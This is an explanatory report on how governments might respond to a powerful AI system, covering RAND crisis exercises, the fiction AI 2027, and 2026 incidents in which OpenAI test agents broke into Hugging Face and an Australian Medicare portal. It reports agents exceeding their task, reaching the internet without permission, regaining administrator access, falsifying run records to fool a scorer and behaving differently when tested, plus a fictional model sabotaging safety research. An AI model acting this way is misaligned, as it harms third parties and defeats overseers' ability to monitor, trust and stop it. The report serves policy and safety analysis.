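# How governments would respond to the discovery of a powerful AI system

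## What a government would have found, and what it could do

A government that discovers a powerful AI system has to decide what to do before it understands the system. A government has discovered a system once its officials have credible evidence that it exists, whoever built it. That evidence might be a company's own test results, an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory, or a series of computer intrusions that no human team seems to be directing. Officials can destroy the system, seize and study it, restrict it, use it, or share control of it with other governments. They can also wait until they fully understand it, but it may keep running in the meantime.

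In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, urged the government to plan for a technological surprise that puts China ahead and for a loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Fourteen months later, Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposed a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, still found extensive work on preventing them but very little on what to do once one has begun.

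### Weights, copies and agents

The system is, for most purposes, a file of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A copy of the file works as well as the original, and anyone who has either one and enough computers can run the model. Developers rarely disclose the size of their best models, but a trillion weights at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

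An agent is a running copy of a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. One set of weights can run as thousands of agents at once if the owner has enough chips.

Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running a finished one. The largest systems need data centres that are hard to hide and can draw a gigawatt or more, as Simon Koser, co-founder of an AI start-up, told R&D World (2026). Running a single copy takes perhaps one or a few servers with enough memory to hold the whole file. So a government has a fair chance of noticing a system while somebody is building it, but a much poorer chance of noticing that somebody has moved it.

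### Where the system might be

A government has the most leverage over a system held by a domestic company, because it can reach the company's offices, staff and any data centre on its own soil. But it seldom has the weights, and copies may be spread across several places. Anthropic, an American frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models), offers its Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Working copies are therefore probably on several companies' machines, some possibly abroad. Fable 5.2 is a closed-weight model, meaning that Anthropic has not published the weights, so officials would have only a few firms to contact. If Anthropic had published them, even complete control of the company would not give officials control of the system.

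If the system is in a rival state, the government cannot reach its weights, chips or engineers. It does control its own network defences, its chip exports and whatever its intelligence services can obtain. A rival's model with public weights is a partial exception, because any government can study it, though none can withdraw it. In July 2026 the American and British government testing bodies jointly examined one such model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack.

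The system might also be acting on networks with no operator at all. Mitre allowed for this when he described an AI able to "break out of the box" and behave as an independent actor. A government controls the computers, network providers and power supply within its borders, but not copies on foreign machines, whose owners may not know what they are hosting. Vermeer, also of RAND, examined three measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else, which suggests how little physical control a government would have.

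Finally, the system may be in another country that is not a rival. Most governments would be in this position most of the time, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the American company OpenAI released it. Britain had early access to a very capable system but no physical control of its weights. A government in that position needs the developer's consent or, if the developer refuses, the host state's help.

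### Five responses, and how they combine

Destroying a system means deletion: erasing every known copy of the weights. An unknown copy defeats the whole exercise.

A government could seize the system, taking legal or physical control of it from its owner. It could then retain the weights under guard, much as the United States and Russia keep the last declared stocks of smallpox virus. The system would normally be studied under containment, which means cutting it off from networks, tools and outside people without deleting its weights.

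A government that restricts a system leaves it with its owner but limits who may run it, or for what purposes. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example; *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) describes the order as a withdrawal from the market. A government that uses the system runs it for its own ends, such as defending networks, gathering intelligence or doing research. A government that shares control gives other governments a real say over the weights or over decisions to run them, as the United States proposed to do with atomic energy in 1946.

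Officials can combine these options. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 was a mild and cooperative case. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) relays Google's account that it worked with the US government on screening and testing before release, then gave cyber defenders access before anyone else. The launch combined study, restriction and use, without any seizure.

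The mixture arises because a model's skill at finding software flaws is a reason both to keep it from attackers and to give it to defenders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers. Of the five, deletion is the hardest to combine with the others, because a government that has erased every copy of the system can no longer study, use or share it.

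### How an AI system differs from a bomb or a virus stock

Officials will reach for precedents, and the two obvious ones are nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Both help up to a point.

An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon or a virus. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that produce them are large. A virus multiplies easily, but growing and keeping a stock takes living cells, a suitable laboratory and trained people. Copying a model's weights takes almost no effort, and the copy can cross a border in the time a large download takes. A public release cannot be undone, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks then spread "internationally and irreversibly". Koser suggested that governments could watch data centres as they watch uranium enrichment. That works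 reasonably well while a new frontier model is being made, but badly once it is finished, because a thief or a fleeing employee needs only the file and somewhere to run it.

People can still know how to make a nuclear bomb, a virus or an AI model after it is destroyed, but what else they need to make another differs. Someone who knows how to build a bomb must find the fissile material. Someone with a virus's published genome sequence must rebuild the virus in a laboratory, which takes skill and equipment. After an AI model is deleted, the people who trained it still know how they did it, their code and data may exist, and competitors are working along similar lines. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber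 Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

So deleting one company's model would probably delay the arrival of a comparable one by months, or longer if governments also held back other developers. This estimate is based on the gap between models that companies released in the ordinary way. A system from a secret, unusual breakthrough could have a longer lead, and deleting it would then cause a longer delay.

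The comparison is weakest when it comes to acting independently. An AI agent can pursue a goal through many steps and change its approach when one fails, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, and a virus replicates and mutates, sometimes disastrously, but does not plan. Weights on a disconnected drive are as inert as any other file, and a government could lock them in a vault for decades, but the hazard would return when officials ran the model to study it.

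In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it against real targets. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. The incident was far from the worst case, because the agents had an operator who could stop them, but it shows that a specialist government laboratory is not automatically a safe place to keep such a system running.

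### What the strongest systems could do in late 2026

The best public evidence on hacking comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built as its hardest test. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that it has no deliberately planted way in. The agents began with a network connection and no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

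GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. The median run by the same model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the test to hold for much longer.

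The result has substantial caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there was no human security team to respond, and the software patches dated from before September. Help Net Security notes that a misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the findings a floor for what the two models can do.

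Governments have a second reason for concern because AI now speeds up the development of better AI. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, put the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and called the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose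 from 23% in March to 46% in October. These figures are OpenAI's own, and the company adds that humans remain central to the work.

A government should expect the system's abilities to be uneven, perhaps better than most specialists at breaking into networks and still unreliable at routine office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Officials could easily overstate or understate the danger of such a system, depending on which tests they see first.

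### The order of the decisions

The choice among the five responses depends on facts that officials will not have at the start. They must establish what the system is and who, if anyone, controls it, because if they get the controller wrong they may act against the wrong company or country. If the system is doing harm, they must stop it, preferably without wiping the logs and weights needed to explain what happened. If the system is in private hands, they must also establish what the law allows the state to seize, freeze or delete. A government can properly choose between destroying and keeping the weights only after it has secured them, which it may never manage if the system is in a rival state. Its choices will also affect people in other countries who had no part in them, so it has to consider whether it is entitled to decide alone, whom to tell, and whether to share control.

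Real cases cover only parts of this sequence. The closest evidence of how officials might behave when the whole sequence happens at once comes from exercises in which they have role-played it.

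## What officials choose in simulated AI crises

Much of the published evidence comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. The players simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, made up of the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council, and advise the President on how to respond to a crisis involving advanced AI.

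### How RAND runs the exercises

A session lasts two hours, takes 10 to 16 players and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat the same scenario with many groups. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. The others each speak for a department, such as State or the Treasury, but need not imitate its current head. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known security weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today.

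In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and decide what to recommend. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process and then review their earlier decisions. Some groups also work out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

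RAND's analysts then review the notes from every run of a scenario for the judgments that decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. This makes the exercises better evidence of what officials think they lack than of what they would do.

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions, each using one of nine scenarios and together totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the team. By July 2026 RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gave the number of sessions as "hundreds" on its web page. RAND publishes the results scenario by scenario under the title *Infinite Potential*. The first report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers Two Moonshots, in which China announces a crash programme to build AGI and an American company claims to have already built it.

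### Robot Insurgency

One scenario deals directly with an AI that nobody is in charge of. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks and machines worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

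RAND's published list of participants shows who was in the room:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
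| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats, and 11 of those were in run 4, the last one. They included former deputy secretaries, and RAND had invited people from the intelligence agencies and from the departments responsible for defence, diplomacy, finance and trade. But Smith and colleagues report the four discussions together and do not list what each group recommended, so readers cannot tell whether the officials in run 4 chose differently from the mostly junior analysts in run 3.

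#### Before the players knew who was responsible

All four groups tried to work out who had launched the attack, because most of their other decisions depended on the answer. If China had done it, players saw it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the government guessed wrong, it could lose the partner it most needed or even start a war.

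The players settled on measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attacks: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Players who could not tell whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. A government that has just discovered a powerful AI system will probably be in the same position, because it will know little about what the system might do next.

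Players had more doubts about a general shutdown than about any other option. Every group wanted to switch off machines that might be infected and isolate critical infrastructure from attack. But every group also questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown, and asked for narrower options. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous and which to disconnect first. They had no such list, so they relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

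Even a narrow shutdown would depend on the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, and two groups discussed what that would mean for security and civil rights. The players expected their emergency measures to do serious economic and social harm, but did not know how much.

#### After they learned that it was a rogue AI

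All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of the model, either in a government laboratory or with help from AI companies. In every run, at least some players wanted the country to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for defence.

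The groups wanted to destroy one AI system, keep copies of it for study and build others to fight it. These aims can conflict, because an electromagnetic pulse, for example, could wreck the machines that hold the copies. Smith and colleagues do not record how any group would have chosen between destroying the agents and capturing them.

All four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up well before a crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also feared that China or another state would exploit the chaos, and asked for ways to deter it. This shows that American players would probably try to contact Beijing, but nobody in the exercise played the Chinese government, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would respond or believe them.

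The sharpest disagreement the report describes was over what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying robots and vehicles that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed to end the crisis. Two groups discussed the question, and neither reached a consensus.

Every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications everyone planned to use. If ordinary communications had failed or the agents had been listening, much of that response would have failed too.

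In the scenario, AI agents spread across the world before the players know what they are facing. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point, but their conclusion depends heavily on that premise.

### When the dangerous system also has ordinary users

The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency have no owner and benefit nobody, so officials have little reason to keep them running. The choice is harder when criminals or terrorists misuse a model that other people find useful.

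*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift, played by 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' decisions depended partly on whether the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by pursuing particular threat actors, and on how far to put security ahead of science and commerce. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whatever the government did about the models.

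In the European exercises, the model's owner was part of the problem. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60, around three times as many as in the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

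Their crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly supported its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. This complication is realistic, since AISI found that open models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

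The European officials spent part of their time debating whether they had a national crisis or an unusually bad version of an everyday problem. If they acted against the developer, they would have to admit that the government had failed to oversee it, and they would damage a company they regarded as a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them, even though it had an interest in making the model look safe.

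The players proposed protecting critical infrastructure through measures such as restricting access to FlowGPT and staging mock attacks on vulnerable systems. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

For the future, officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, a review of how exposed their infrastructure was, and their own experts to test models. They also wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. One suggestion was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

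### The Canadian workshop

The Canadian exercise was further from a real emergency. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted them with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants discussed five possible states of the world in 2030, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In the mildest, AI progress has stalled. In the worst, humans have lost control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

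The participants' recommendations included arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers, limits on systems that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, and safeguards to stop one person, company or country from taking control of the most powerful AI. The most far-reaching was to prevent anyone in the world from building AGI or superintelligence until the risk had been judged tolerable through a legitimate and qualified process. They also recommended that, if the leading powers refused to cooperate, other governments lay the groundwork for agreements those powers could join later.

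Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe what governments might do about a rogue superintelligence in its early stages. Governments would follow a prearranged joint plan to isolate or destroy the data centre where it was running. If it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and much of the world's computing, so they would need non-digital backups. Cass-Beggs and da Mota put prevention first because they believe humans would probably be unable to stop such a system once it could outthink them. This part of their report is adapted from a background paper that participants received before the workshop, so it is weaker evidence of what Canadian officials thought than the recommendations that came out of the discussion. Even those recommendations did not necessarily have every participant's support.

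### Where the three groups differed

The American players focused on identifying an attacker, retaliating and deterring other states. The Europeans worried more about a company, especially how to get honest information from it and whether they could bear the consequences of acting against it. The Canadians concentrated on international rules that would apply before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

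The Americans wanted a private channel with China for emergencies, and the Ottawa report called on Washington and Beijing to prepare for wider cooperation. The European officials did not agree in advance that potential adversaries should receive any intelligence, though their crisis involved criminals and did not threaten every country as the rogue agents did.

These differences fit what each country could do. The United States has the means to attack a system and hosts many of the leading developers, while Canada has much less influence over what those developers build. But the organisers also gave the groups different problems. Nobody asked the German, Dutch and French officials to deal with rogue agents, or the American players to turn against a company their government had subsidised. If the groups had exchanged scenarios, many of their preferences might have changed.

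### A fictional vote on a suspect model

Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the European exercises all begin after somebody has caused harm. A government might instead have to decide what to do about a valuable model that its developers only suspect of deceiving them. *AI 2027*, a work of fiction that forecasters published in 2025, describes such a decision in detail.

In the story, the leading American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its model Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety research. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some safety tasks, as if the noise had interfered with an effort to do badly. Tools that examine the model's internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover. After an employee leaks the concerns to the press, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government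 representatives.

Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese developer is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or quickly negotiate a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive offers a compromise: give the model more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

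The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and later AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory that lets its copies coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and puts the same questions to isolated copies saved at different dates. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

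The same writers made up both votes, so neither is evidence of how real officials would behave. They also say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The argument before the vote is the useful part, because the committee must decide whether to give up something very valuable on circumstantial evidence. The slowdown ending also suggests that officials could contain a model and question saved copies of it before deciding whether to delete it.

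In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, the leading company has two strong competitors one month behind. A government that stopped the leading company's model would soon face the same decision about two more.

### How much weight the exercises can bear

The samples are small, and the organisers did not choose the players at random. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI or national security and for policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A real Principals Committee would probably include people who had thought much less about AI. The officials in the exercises came from the United States, Canada and three western European countries, so the results cannot show how a Chinese or Indian cabinet would decide.

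The scenarios also influenced the players' choices. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to attack the AI after they were briefed that uncontrolled agents with unknown motives had carried out a deadly cyberattack and were still spreading. The European officials worried about acting against a national champion because their scenario included one. RAND's method also involves asking what players would need in a crisis, so it was likely to produce a list of missing capabilities and plans.

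Players also don't face the consequences of their mistakes. When a player orders a shutdown, nobody loses electricity and no company sues. Fotescu, an expert quoted in the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, made this point about a different exercise, saying that a game cannot reproduce the emotions of people in a real war, who feel that their existence is at stake. Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is preparedness rather than prediction.

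For these reasons, the exercises are poor evidence of how often a government would attack, capture or spare an AI system. They are better evidence of the practical obstacles. Players should be more willing to take drastic action in a game than they would be in office, because it has no real consequences. Yet all four American groups, some of whose members had held senior government posts, doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown. A real committee would face the same obstacles and would also have to answer for the damage.

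Two other findings are fairly robust because they appeared in both the American and the European exercises, which had different players and scenarios. Officials struggled to work out what they were dealing with, which delayed or divided their response. They also depended on private companies for much of the information and expertise they needed. In Robot Insurgency, the government needed network operators to tell it what the agents were doing, and perhaps AI companies to help analyse them. In the European exercises, the company that had built the dangerous model was the main source of information about it.

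## Establishing what the system is and who controls it

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. Nobody worked out whose agents they were until nine days after the attack began. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also during testing, and the Australian government did not hear about it for 84 days.

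These cases were easier than the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, because the agents had an owner that kept detailed records and eventually cooperated. In either case, officials have to find out whose system it is, what it can do, whether anyone can stop it and how many copies exist. They also have to judge the person who told them about it.

### Who reported it, and why

A government will often hear about a powerful system from someone with an interest in how the government responds. The officials in the European exercises worried that a developer would play down the danger, but a competitor might exaggerate it. An employee who comes forward may have seen only one team's results, and a victim sees only what happened on its own machines. Officials should therefore ask for the logs and test records behind a report and find out who else has checked them.

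In the Medicare case, the government depended on the developer, OpenAI, to establish what had happened. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. On 18 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian government body, the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

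OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. Services Australia staff first saw the email the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident as low-impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September.

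For about 55 of the 84 days nobody knew about the breach, and for the other 29 OpenAI knew but had not told the government. The government then took nine more days to tell its own leader and AI specialists.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A government therefore can't conclude from a lack of reports that nothing has happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

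Early reports also change, and even a cooperative owner may not know everything its agents have done. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to have been "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the inquiry's hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

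### Whose system it is

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before the owner of the AI agents did. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July and took credentials, some internal data and private code. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

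Both guesses were sensible but wrong. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. No human attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Officials who accepted the company's guesses would have looked for a criminal gang or a hostile state.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network, but staff did not link the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators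 had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

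The match required evidence from both companies. If the agents had belonged to a company in a rival state, the match might have depended on whether the two governments were willing to warn each other.

OpenAI could have understood the problem sooner. By late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scans to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The company took the store offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure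 to notice or act on several warnings.

The alerts were easy to explain away because hacking is expected during a hacking test. A government's own laboratory could make the same mistake.

Officials may identify a model without learning who controls it. A customer, a thief or anyone who has downloaded public weights may be running somebody else's model. Technical traces can also mislead. OpenAI's agents, for example, worked partly through other people's accounts. Even when officials identify the right company, they may misread its intentions. OpenAI built the models, owned the computers and set the tests, but nobody there had ordered an attack on Hugging Face.

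### What it can do

A system's past actions are the firmest evidence of its abilities. After 13 July, nobody could reasonably doubt that OpenAI's models could break into a real company. But past actions show only the minimum a system can do, so officials will also want tests. The results will depend on how much time, money and software the testers give the model and whether its safeguards are on.

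Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this had become more common and could hide dangerous abilities. A model that scores low may still have the ability being tested. Testers can disguise the test as ordinary work, compare the model's behaviour with and without obvious signs of a test, and read its written reasoning. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model may still detect the test, or its written reasoning may omit the real reasons for its behaviour.

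The Hugging Face agents went further and altered some of the evidence, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents researched ways to falsify their records to get past this check, although OpenAI had not set one up, as far as METR understood. About 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

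That is a serious problem for a government that relies on a system's logs. Investigators need records from equipment the system can't reach, such as separate network monitors, to compare with the agents' own transcripts. The faulty tasks suggest that officials could also make the opposite error, since a model can behave alarmingly in a badly designed test. They should check the test before drawing conclusions about what the model would do elsewhere.

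METR's work also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they seemed to have wanted information on how the scorer worked more than the solutions. A government that had acted on the first account might have protected the wrong information.

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the incident, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging companies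 from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions and says the report notes any important information that OpenAI removed. The investigation's scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident.

An official facing a crisis can't wait for an investigation like this to finish. METR has since proposed that independent researchers investigate the root causes of serious incidents, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. In the first hours, a government should find out which model was running, what tools and network access it had, which safeguards were on, and whether it is still active. New tests can follow over the next few days. Questions about what in the model's training caused the behaviour can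 usually wait, unless the developer wants to run the model again.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in the attack log, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A government should have a suitable model ready in advance to run on its own machines, which would also keep sensitive evidence under its control.

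### Whether anyone can stop it, and how many copies exist

A company may sincerely but wrongly claim to have stopped its system. OpenAI believed it had dealt with the compromised software store by 7 July. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this.

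The shutdown took several days, even though it happened inside one company that wanted the models off. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the hacking test that the agents had been taking. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the same family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July OpenAI found another saved version of the model and shut that down too. Officials should assume that an assurance like the one from 23 July covers only the copies the company knows about, and check it against network traffic and the use of computing power.

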